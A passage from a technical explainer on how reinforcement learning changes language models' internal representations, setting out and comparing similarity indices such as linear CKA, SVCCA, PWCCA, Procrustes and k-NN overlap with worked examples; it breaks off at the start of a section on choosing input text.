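# Measuring how far reinforcement learning changes a language model's internal representations: CKA, SVCCA, Procrustes and related indices

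## Checkpoints, hidden states and the question being asked

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, changes those numbers. To measure how much, researchers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, before and after RL. They run the same text through both checkpoints and use a formula called a similarity index to score how alike the two sets of numbers are at each layer. Common indices include centered kernel alignment (CKA), SVCCA, orthogonal Procrustes and nearest-neighbour overlap, and each is sensitive to some kinds of change and not others. Checkpoints from before and after RL usually score near the top of the scale, and many researchers take this as evidence that RL reuses what the earlier model contained.

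### From tokens to next-token scores

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that share one design. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one. What follows, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it, is a long series of additions. In each layer an attention block gathers information from the current token and the tokens before it, and adds the result to the current token's vector. A feed-forward block then processes the vector at each position separately and adds a result of its own. The running total for one token at one layer is the hidden state. Researchers also call it the token's residual stream, a usage that *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) follows. In the notation of *A Geometric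 Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, layer ℓ does this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer, L, the model rescales the hidden state (layer normalisation, LN) and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, W_U, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the model draws its next token from them:

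$$p(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

Researchers compare hidden states because nothing else connects the layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel between layers and between token positions in a standard transformer, because every attention head and feed-forward block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. If RL changes a weight in layer 5 and the change affects the model's output on some text, the effect has to pass through the hidden states for that text.

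To compare two checkpoints, researchers stack each one's hidden states from a given layer into an activation matrix with N rows, one per input, and D columns, one per dimension of the hidden state. D is 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one row per token, while *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses one row per prompt, averaging the hidden states over the prompt's tokens. In both cases, matching rows in the two matrices must come from the same input, so researchers fix the text in advance and feed it to both checkpoints. If the checkpoints generated their own text, it would soon differ and the rows would no longer match. RL changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so the layers match up too. A model with 40 layers gives 40 pairs of matrices and, for any one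 index, 40 scores.

### Training stages and starting checkpoints

A modern model goes through several other kinds of training before RL. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and its token counts show the scale.

- Pre-training: the model practises predicting the next token of general text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens of it for Olmo 3.
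- Mid-training: the same exercise continues on a smaller, selected set rich in mathematics, code and reasoning, 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the model trains to imitate given responses to prompts.
- Distillation: SFT in which a stronger model wrote the responses.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR): the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

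Many recipes add a preference stage between SFT and RLVR, in which the model trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The stages are also not sharply defined. Runwal and colleagues note that "mid-training" has meant training on longer documents, training on higher-quality data late in the process, and training on instructions and worked reasoning to prepare for RL.

RLVR needs a rule for turning rewards into weight changes, and a widely used one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the details for a model called R1-Zero. For each question the model writes 16 answers. A program rewards an answer for being correct and for keeping to the required format. Each answer's "advantage" is then its reward measured against the rest of its group:

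$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, their advantages are all 0, and the rewards don't push the probability of any answer up or down.

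Two further terms in the objective limit how much the model changes. One caps the benefit from changing an answer's probability too much in a single update, and the other adds a small penalty as the model drifts from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run, so the penalty slowed R1-Zero's drift without tying it to its starting point. The algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's internal representations will stay close to the original ones.

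Each training stage normally starts from the weights produced by the previous one. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes this sequence for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2: mid-training, SFT, preference training, a first round of RLVR, and a second round of RLVR. The starting checkpoint of an RL run is the model that goes into it, so the second round's starting checkpoint has already been trained with RL.

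Published comparisons often call the starting checkpoint the "base" model, a term that strictly belongs to a model fresh from pre-training. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) uses "the original base model" for whatever stood at the beginning of its GRPO run. DeepSeek's own list of base models for distillation includes Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which its maker, Meta, had already tuned to follow instructions. The looseness matters most in a much-used trio of small models, which Chan and colleagues arrange into two pairs:

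| Training under study | Model in the "base" role | Model in the "reasoning" role |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (distillation) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| RLVR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B |

The same model is the reasoning model in one row and the base model in the next. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 800,000 examples, so it already wrote long chains of reasoning before the RL run in the second row. A high similarity score for that row would mean that RL kept the representations of a distilled reasoning model, but it would not show whether RL would have kept those of a pre-trained model. Chan and colleagues also include pairs that start from plain Qwen2.5 models, which give more direct evidence about this.

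Even an RL run "from base" may start from a model that has already trained on instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models by applying RLVR directly to Olmo 3 Base, without SFT. But the developers of Olmo 3 Base had deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in its mid-training mix to prepare it for later stages. Runwal and colleagues compare every pair of base, mid-trained and RL checkpoints, which lets them attribute a change to either mid-training or RL.

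### Reuse or rebuild

RL can greatly change a model's behavior. During RL, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It is much less clear what changes inside the model accompany such a gain.

If RL leaves the representations almost intact, it may have changed mainly how the model uses them, and earlier findings about the model may still apply. Researchers might then not have to repeat their work after every RL run to fit probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property of the text from the hidden states, or to find steering vectors, which are directions that shift the model's behaviour when added to the hidden states. If RL rebuilds the representations, neither conclusion follows, and an old probe may be tracking a direction that no longer carries the property. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) notes that GRPO updates all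 of a model's parameters, so a direction found before training may not survive it.

Much of the existing debate is about outputs. *Capsule Lens* (2026) reports that some researchers think RLVR only sharpens a model's preference among solutions it could already produce, and may even narrow its range, while others find that prolonged RL lets models reach solutions they could not reach before. Research on model internals is similarly divided. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) lists several interpretability studies that point to reuse of existing internal structure, while *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) cites work in which fine-tuning creates new directions for features related to reasoning. These findings do not directly contradict each other, because "fine-tuning" in both cases covers SFT as well as RL, and the two may well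 have different effects.

The most direct test of that difference comes from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They took nine pairs of models, each a starting model and the reasoning model trained from it, and tried to reproduce the reasoning model's behavior by steering the starting model. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or backtracking, and for each category found a steering vector that leads the starting model to do the same thing. The starting model then wrote the solution. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's hidden state to choose a category and applied the matching vector.

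For the four pairs that differed only by RL, this hybrid recovered about 76% of the performance gap on mathematics problems while steering only 5–12% of tokens. For the four distilled pairs, it recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, and that distillation installs new ones. But the hybrid uses the finished reasoning model throughout, so it shows only that the starting model can carry out the steps when something else supplies the timing. All four RL-trained models also come from one family, Open-Reasoner-Zero. A ninth model, QwQ-32B, went through SFT and then RL, and its hybrid recovered only about 20%.

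*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives a more constructive picture of RL. The researchers pre-trained a small transformer on chains of elementary symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. They then applied RL with a reward based only on whether the final answer was correct. RL first made the elementary steps more reliable. The model then began to merge several steps into single valid moves, which it reused until they formed a stable repertoire. The result carried over to Qwen3-4B, a real language model, on a task of simplifying Boolean circuits. After GRPO, it could find valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that its starting checkpoint rarely found in 1,024.

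Both findings can be true, because a new procedure can consist entirely of old steps. Whether that counts as reuse depends on whether one is counting steps or procedures. Comparisons of hidden states instead measure whether the space in which a model represents its inputs has kept its shape. In their version of the reuse reading, Chan and colleagues argue that RLVR improves the paths a model takes through an existing landscape of meanings and leaves the landscape mostly as it was. If so, a model could well acquire a new procedure without much change to the space. RL might also preserve the broad arrangement of hidden states but change the fine detail, or leave the early layers intact but substantially change the late ones.

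### The appeal of one score per layer

Venhoff and colleagues had to train autoencoders (small networks that sort hidden states into categories) and search over layers and category counts. They also had to use a language model to name and grade the categories, and optimise three sets of steering vectors for every model. A similarity index requires none of this. Runwal and colleagues ran 200 prompts of each type through each checkpoint, averaged the hidden states and calculated a score for each layer.

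An index also needs no labels, only the same text run through both checkpoints, so researchers can apply it to web pages, mathematics problems or any other text. Fitting a probe requires the right answer for each input; Chan and colleagues used news articles already sorted by topic. Because most of the indices run from 0 to 1 whatever the scale of the hidden states, a researcher can also compare layer 5 with layer 30 and see at which depth two checkpoints diverge.

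The score measures the geometry of hidden states (how they are arranged relative to one another), but the question is about behaviour and dispositions, meaning what a model does and what it would do in untested situations. Chan and colleagues rely on linear CKA for much of their own case, but they caution against reading it as a direct proxy for whether two models are equivalent on a task.

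## How the similarity indices are calculated

X is the starting checkpoint's activation matrix at some layer, and Y is the RL checkpoint's matrix at the same layer. Each has N rows, one per input, and D columns, one per dimension. The most direct comparison subtracts one matrix from the other and adds up the differences. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), a study of why RL erases less of a model's earlier knowledge than SFT does, measured such distances in a small image classifier. Chan and colleagues use a slightly less strict measure, dimension-wise correlation. They correlate each column of X with the same column of Y and average the D results.

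Both measures depend on the axes, so they would register a large change if a network held the same information along different axes. This makes them almost useless for comparing two networks with different random starting weights, because dimension 7 of one network has nothing to do with dimension 7 of the other. Most similarity indices come from research on such networks, so their designers made them insensitive to rotation. An RL checkpoint, however, inherits its axes from the starting checkpoint. A rotation between the two would be a real effect of training, and most of the indices below would miss it.

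The technical word for this insensitivity is invariance. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, define it for an index m and a family of transformations. The index is invariant to the family if

$$m(X, Y) = m\big(\varphi(X), \varphi'(Y)\big)$$

for every φ and φ′ in it. The two matrices may therefore undergo different transformations, and the score still doesn't move. Four families matter here:

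- Translation adds the same vector to every row. The distances between inputs stay the same.
- Rotation multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QᵀQ = I. Reflections and swaps of axes count as rotations too. Distances and angles both stay the same.
- Uniform scaling multiplies every entry by one positive number. Angles stay the same and distances grow or shrink together.
- An invertible linear map multiplies X by any matrix A that has an inverse. It can stretch one direction a thousandfold and shrink another, so in general neither distances nor angles survive.

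A perfect score means only that the two matrices are the same up to the transformations the index is invariant to, and some families of indices are invariant to a much wider range of transformations than others.

### Linear CKA

Linear CKA compares how each model arranges the inputs relative to one another, without matching one model's dimensions with the other's. It does this in three steps.

1. Centre both matrices, by subtracting from each column its mean over the N inputs.
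2. Multiply each matrix by its own transpose, which gives K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. These are Gram matrices, with N rows and N columns. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the hidden states for inputs i and j, which is large and positive when the two point the same way.
3. Treat K and L as two lists of N² numbers and take the cosine of the angle between them.

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

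The formula comes from work on kernels, which are functions that score how similar two inputs are. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, wanted a way to choose a good kernel for a classifier. They prove that centred alignment always lies between 0 and 1, and they give a simple case where the earlier, uncentred version goes wrong. Some points lie at (−1, 0) with the label −1, the rest lie at (1, 0) with the label +1, and the kernel is x·x′ + 1. This kernel separates the two groups perfectly, but its uncentred alignment with the labels is only 0.71 when the groups are of equal size. Its centred alignment is 1 whatever the proportions. On one benchmark dataset, the correlation with a kernel's accuracy was 0.95 for centred alignment and −0.45 for uncentred alignment.

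Leaving out the centring can raise or lower the score for hidden states. If the hidden states in each checkpoint share a large constant component, every entry of both Gram matrices is large and positive, and the cosine between the matrices is near 1 however much the rest of the representation has changed.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced CKA as an index for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They note that CKA with plain inner products, called linear CKA, equals the RV coefficient, a statistic from 1976. They also tried a kernel that can give more weight to pairs of inputs that lie close together. The two versions gave similar results in most experiments, and they used linear CKA by default.

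A case with three prompts shows the arithmetic. Let the starting checkpoint's centred hidden states for prompts A, B and C be (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Let the RL checkpoint's be (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that it no longer distinguishes B from C at all. The Gram matrices are

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2&-2\\-2&2&0\\-2&0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2&-2\\-2&1&1\\-2&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

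Multiplying K and L entry by entry and adding up the products gives 36. The squares of K's entries sum to 40 and those of L's entries to 36, so linear CKA is 36/√(40 × 36), or 0.95. The score is high because most of the spread in both models is between A and the other two prompts, and that part hasn't changed.

Gram matrices grow with the square of the number of inputs. With 10,000 tokens, each would have 100 million entries. An algebraic identity avoids this, because the sum of products of Gram entries equals the sum of squared inner products between columns:

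$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm, written with a subscript F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. All three matrices are D by D, so for a model with 1,536 dimensions each has about 2.4 million entries, regardless of the number of tokens. In the three-prompt case, YᵀX has a single non-zero entry, 6, so the numerator is again 36.

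Kornblith and colleagues give a third way to write the score, which is less useful for computing it but explains its behaviour best. Any centred activation matrix has principal directions, a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. Let λᵢ be the variance along X's i-th principal direction and uᵢ the list of the N inputs' positions along it, rescaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. Then

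$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

The inner product ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is the correlation between the inputs' positions along the two directions. Each match is weighted by the product of the two directions' variances. If training doesn't change a direction's variance, this weight is the variance squared, so a direction with ten times the variance of another has a hundred times the weight.

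### SVCCA and its weighted variant

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) built singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) from two older techniques. It gives the same weight to every direction it keeps.

The first step is a singular value decomposition (SVD) of each matrix, which finds its principal directions and how far the inputs spread along each one. Raghu and colleagues keep the fewest leading directions of X that together account for 99% of the variance and drop the rest as noise. They then do the same for Y. The numbers of directions kept, m_X and m_Y, may differ.

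The second step is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It looks for one weighted sum of X's surviving directions and one weighted sum of Y's that correlate across the inputs as strongly as possible. The correlation of this best pair is ρ₁. CCA then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pair already found, and continues until the smaller matrix has no directions left. No search is necessary, because the answer comes from a second SVD. As Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set it out, the canonical correlations are the singular values of

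$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$$

where Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariance matrices within each model and Σ_XY is the covariance matrix between them. The two outer factors rescale every direction to a variance of 1. From here on it makes no difference whether a direction had a variance of 100 or of 5.

The last step averages the correlations:

$$\text{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{\min(m_X,m_Y)}\sum_i \rho_i$$

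Raghu and colleagues explain that CCA alone is not enough because it can't distinguish noise from useful information. For example, a representation A might have 50 dimensions, while B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A. The remaining 150 are noise in B but carry other useful information in C. CCA gives A and B exactly the same correlations as A and C, although A captures all the useful information in B and only part of it in C. Truncating the representations before applying CCA removes B's noise, provided that noise has low variance and useful information doesn't.

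There is some evidence for the assumption that a few high-variance directions hold everything a network needs. In an image classifier with a layer of 512 neurons, the 25 leading directions that SVCCA found were enough for nearly full accuracy. But that network had only ten classes to tell apart. Kornblith and colleagues compared image classifiers on the same ten classes and found that two networks shared a subspace of about ten dimensions in the last hidden layer. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so there is much less reason to expect a few high-variance directions to be enough.

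Papers don't all use the 99%-of-variance cut-off, so their SVCCA scores may differ because of the cut-off alone. In their appendix, Raghu and colleagues apply the 99% rule to the sum of the singular values. Variances are the squares of singular values, so this generally keeps more directions than applying the rule to the variance. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) compare independently trained language models and keep a fixed 64 or 128 directions instead of using a threshold. They also fit the directions on one set of texts, calculate the correlations on another, and add a baseline with one model's rows shuffled.

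Morcos and colleagues object to the plain average in the last step because it treats canonical directions as equally important. They tracked networks through training and compared each layer with its own final state. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had settled. The 100 directions that stabilised early stayed stable, while the 100 least stable kept drifting. They conclude that the drifting directions are probably noise. Including these directions in the average makes two networks look less alike than they are in the ways that matter.

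Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives each correlation a weight according to how much of one model's activity its direction accounts for. With hᵢ as the inputs' positions along X's i-th canonical direction, rescaled to length 1, and xⱼ as the j-th column of X:

$$\text{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\lvert\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\rvert$$

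PWCCA takes its weights from X only, so swapping the two models can change the score. A comparison across RL therefore requires choosing whether the starting checkpoint or the RL checkpoint supplies the weights. If the starting checkpoint does, a direction that RL has strengthened from almost nothing gets little weight. Kornblith and colleagues show that PWCCA is closely related to linear regression, because squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns its formula into the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains.

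### Orthogonal Procrustes

Procrustes analysis looks for the rotation that brings one cloud of points as close as possible to another, and then measures the remaining gap. Chan and colleagues credit the method to Schönemann's 1966 solution in the journal *Psychometrika*. The problem is to find

$$\hat Q=\arg\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert Y-XQ\rVert_F^2$$

Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(YᵀXQ), all in Frobenius norms. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best rotation is the one that makes the trace as large as possible. Write the SVD of XᵀY as UΣVᵀ. The maximum is at Q̂ = UVᵀ, where the trace equals the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. This sum is the nuclear norm, written with an asterisk, and the squared residual is

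$$\lVert Y-X\hat Q\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*$$

The raw residual depends on the size of the hidden states. If RL made every hidden state 10% longer and changed nothing else, the squared residual would be 1% of ‖X‖². Dividing the nuclear norm by the sizes of the two matrices removes this effect and gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Procrustes similarity}=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

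Procrustes similarity is closely related to linear CKA, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. Its numerator is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, while linear CKA's is the sum of their squares. Because Procrustes similarity doesn't square them, shared directions with small singular values count for relatively more than they do in CKA.

Some studies report a different quantity under the same name. Chan and colleagues don't use the residual; they look at the fitted rotation itself and ask whether it maps each dimension of one model onto a single dimension of the other or spreads it over many. Because each row of Q̂ has length 1, its squared entries add up to 1, and one can treat them as a probability distribution and take its entropy. Averaging over rows, dividing by the largest possible value and subtracting from 1 gives what they call inverse row entropy:

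$$H_{\text{inv}}=1+\frac{1}{D\log D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\hat Q_{ij}^2\,\log \hat Q_{ij}^2$$

An inverse row entropy of 1 means that each dimension maps onto exactly one dimension, possibly with its sign flipped, and 0 means that each dimension spreads evenly over all of them. The residual and the inverse row entropy can give opposite results. If RL had only rotated the whole space by some arbitrary amount, the residual would be zero but the inverse row entropy would be low. Chan and colleagues chose the inverse row entropy because they want to know whether RL preserved the axes themselves.

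The fitted rotation is much less certain than the residual, though, because the data barely constrain how to rotate directions with low variance. Suppose two models share one strong direction, and each also has twenty weak directions that are unrelated to the other model's. Every rotation of the weak directions among themselves gives the same residual, so the one the SVD returns depends on sampling noise. In real data, the two models' weak directions are usually somewhat related, so one rotation fits best, but it may fit only very slightly better than the others.

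Inverse row entropy does not correct for this, because it weights all D rows equally, whatever their variance. In the case just described, twenty of the twenty-one directions have an arbitrary rotation, and they dominate the average. A low value may therefore mean that training mixed the features, or only that many directions were too weak to align. A value close to 1 is better evidence that the features were preserved, because it is very unlikely unless the weak directions also match.

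Chan and colleagues' results give some reason for caution in interpreting inverse row entropy. For the RLVR pair DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, it is 0.16 on long mathematical reasoning traces and 0.83 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, even though the weights are the same in both cases. If RL had simply rotated the axes of the hidden-state space, the rotation should show up on both kinds of text. The features may really mix more on reasoning traces, or those traces may leave more directions poorly aligned. The entropy cannot separate these explanations, but a residual for the same fits would at least show how well the rotations worked.

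### k-NN overlap and CKNNA

The indices so far summarise the whole cloud of hidden states at once. k-NN overlap asks only whether each input still has the same close neighbours. Chan and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of hidden states in one model, list the k most similar inputs for each input i, and call this list N_k^X(i). They do the same for the other model and then average the agreement between the lists:

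$$\text{k-NN overlap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lvert N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{\lvert N_k^X(i)\cup N_k^Y(i)\rvert}$$

The fraction is the Jaccard index, the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. When the lists partly overlap, it is lower than the plain share of neighbours in common. If 7 of an input's 10 neighbours are the same in both models, the plain share is 0.7, but the two lists contain 13 different inputs, so the Jaccard index is 7/13, or 0.54. A Jaccard index of 0.5 means that two thirds of the neighbours are the same, which sounds like a smaller change. Some other studies report the plain share, so readers need to check which measure a paper uses before comparing its numbers with Chan and colleagues'.

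The overlap depends only on how inputs rank by distance. It stays at 1 if the distances change but every input keeps the same nearest neighbours, and it drops if two almost equally close inputs swap places across the cutoff of the neighbour list. It therefore detects small local rearrangements that barely alter CKA, some of which may be trivial.

CKNNA, or centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, is a compromise between k-NN overlap and CKA. Shenfeld and colleagues use it alongside CKA, and take it from Huh and colleagues' 2024 work on whether different models converge on the same representation. It begins with the same centred tables of inner products, K̄ and L̄, but counts only pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both models:

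$$A(K,L)=\sum_{i\neq j} a_{ij}\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij},\qquad \text{CKNNA}=\frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}}$$

The mask aᵢⱼ is 1 if input j is among the k nearest neighbours of input i in both models, and 0 otherwise. Each of the two terms in the denominator compares a model with itself, so it keeps all of that model's neighbour pairs. The score falls if the models share few neighbours, because the mask then removes most of the numerator. It also falls if the models share neighbours but differ in how similar those neighbours are to the input. If k is large enough to include every input, the mask removes nothing and CKNNA is essentially the same as CKA.

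### The case against invariance to every invertible map

The table shows which transformations leave each index unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues give most of the entries for CKA and the CCA family, and Chan and colleagues prove several for k-NN overlap and the fitted rotation. The other entries follow from the formulas.

| Index | Translation | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
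|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension-wise correlation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CCA, plain average | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if truncation keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Procrustes similarity | Only after centring | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse row entropy of the Procrustes rotation | Only after centring | No | Yes | No |
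| k-NN overlap (cosine) | Only after centring | Yes | Yes | No |
| CKNNA | Only after centring | Yes | Yes | No |

PWCCA fails on rotation because its weights add up absolute values along the axes. The problem affects only the model that supplies the weights.

The last column has been the main point of dispute. Raghu and colleagues wanted their index to be invariant to invertible maps, with good reason. If the next layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W, then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, where A is any invertible matrix, leaves the output exactly the same. It seems odd to count a transformation as a difference in representation if it doesn't change what the network computes.

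Kornblith and colleagues' most clear-cut reply is a theorem about small samples. If there are at least as many dimensions as inputs, and the inputs' hidden states are linearly independent, some invertible map turns any activation matrix into any other. An index that is invariant to all such maps must then give every pair of models the same score. This problem arises with language models. Runwal and colleagues' matrices have 200 rows for each type of prompt, while even a small model such as Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 dimensions. On matrices of that shape, CCA without truncation would normally give 1 for any two models, even if one of them had random weights. Linear CKA still gives different scores for different models, although having few inputs biases it too.

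They also argue that stretching some directions and shrinking others changes what a network goes on to learn, because gradient descent learns fastest along directions with high variance. A rotation has no such effect in the linear case. Two representations that differ by a stretch may support the same function now, but they aren't equivalent starting points for further training. This difference seems relevant for models that go through several training stages.

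They also argue that the amount of variance along a direction is meaningful. Networks trained from different random initializations develop similar high-variance directions. The distances between inputs depend mainly on those directions, and have proved useful in tasks such as image style transfer. An index that is invariant to every invertible linear map gives the same score whether two networks agree only on their highest-variance directions or only on their lowest-variance ones.

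To test the indices, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer design and different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the average CCA correlation, 9.9% for SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. This result strongly favours CKA, but it comes from convolutional networks. They repeated the test on transformers trained to translate from English to German, using more than 75,000 tokens as inputs. On the transformers' hidden states, linear CKA scored 73.6%, SVCCA 75.9%, PWCCA 87.0% and average CCA 90.9%. So for transformers with plenty of tokens, the evidence doesn't favour linear CKA over the CCA family, and the case for it depends on the arguments about sample size and variance.

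### What variance weighting does to the score

A small invented example separates the indices more clearly. Suppose both checkpoints represent one large feature, such as the topic of the text, with a variance of 100. The starting checkpoint also has a small feature with a variance of 5. After RL that feature has gone, and another one with a variance of 5 has taken its place. The two small features are uncorrelated with each other and with the large one. Dividing by the number of inputs for convenience, the matrices in the formulas are

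$$X^{\top}X=Y^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For linear CKA, the numerator is 100², or 10,000. The two norms in the denominator are each √(100² + 5²), so their product is 10,025 and the score is 10,000/10,025, or 0.9975. For Procrustes similarity, the nuclear norm is 100 and the squared size of each matrix is 105, so the score is 100/105, or 0.952. CCA finds one pair of directions with a correlation of 1 and another with a correlation of 0. SVCCA averages the two correlations to get 0.5, if it keeps both pairs. PWCCA weights the correlations by the standard deviations, 10 and √5, and gives 0.817.

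All four numbers measure the same change. Linear CKA falls by only a quarter of a percentage point, even though any linear readout that relied on the small feature, whether a researcher's probe or part of the model's next layer, fails completely.

Two variations help to show what raises the indices. In the first, RL keeps the original small feature but increases its variance from 5 to 50. In the second, each checkpoint has twenty small features, each with a variance of 5, and RL replaces all twenty with unrelated ones, so half of each checkpoint's total variance has no counterpart in the other.

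| Index | One small feature replaced | Small feature kept, variance raised from 5 to 50 | Twenty small features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9975 | 0.916 | 0.952 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.500 |
| SVCCA, all directions kept | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.048 |

Linear CKA falls further when a feature grows than when it disappears or when RL replaces half of the variance, because CKA weights directions by their squared variance. Twenty features with a variance of 5 each have the same total variance as the large feature, but their squared variances add up to only 500, compared with 10,000. Hidden states have more than a thousand dimensions, so many low-variance directions can together hold a substantial part of the variance and still have little effect on CKA. Procrustes similarity weights directions by variance, not squared variance, and gives the more intuitive 0.5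 when half of the variance is replaced.

SVCCA has the opposite fault. Its score doesn't change when a feature is amplified, though a tenfold rise in variance could well be how RL makes a model rely more on something it already represented. Its score for the replaced feature also depends on the truncation rule. The large feature accounts for 95.2% of the variance in the original example. With a threshold of 99%, SVCCA keeps both directions and gives 0.5. With a threshold of 95%, it drops the small feature from both models, compares only the large one, and gives 1. If the 95% rule applies to singular values, as in Raghu and colleagues' appendix, the large feature accounts for only 82% of the total, so SVCCA keeps both directions and the score is again 0.5.

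k-NN overlap reacts strongly to the replacement. To be close neighbours, two inputs have to be similar in both features, and inputs that agree on the old small feature needn't agree on the new one. If the features vary continuously and the small ones are independent of each other, the overlap for any fixed k falls towards zero as one adds inputs, while linear CKA settles at 0.9975.

Whether 0.9975 or 0.5 is the better description depends on what the small feature does. If it is drifting noise like that found by Morcos and colleagues, discounting it, as CKA does, is appropriate. But a later layer can multiply a low-variance feature by large weights, so a feature's variance does not determine its influence on the model's output. No index calculated from X and Y alone accounts for those weights.

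## How text, pooling and sample size affect the score

To build an activation matrix from each of two checkpoints, a researcher has to choose the text, what each row represents and how many rows to use. Each choice can change the score substantially, even with the same checkpoints and index.

### Which text the checkpoints read

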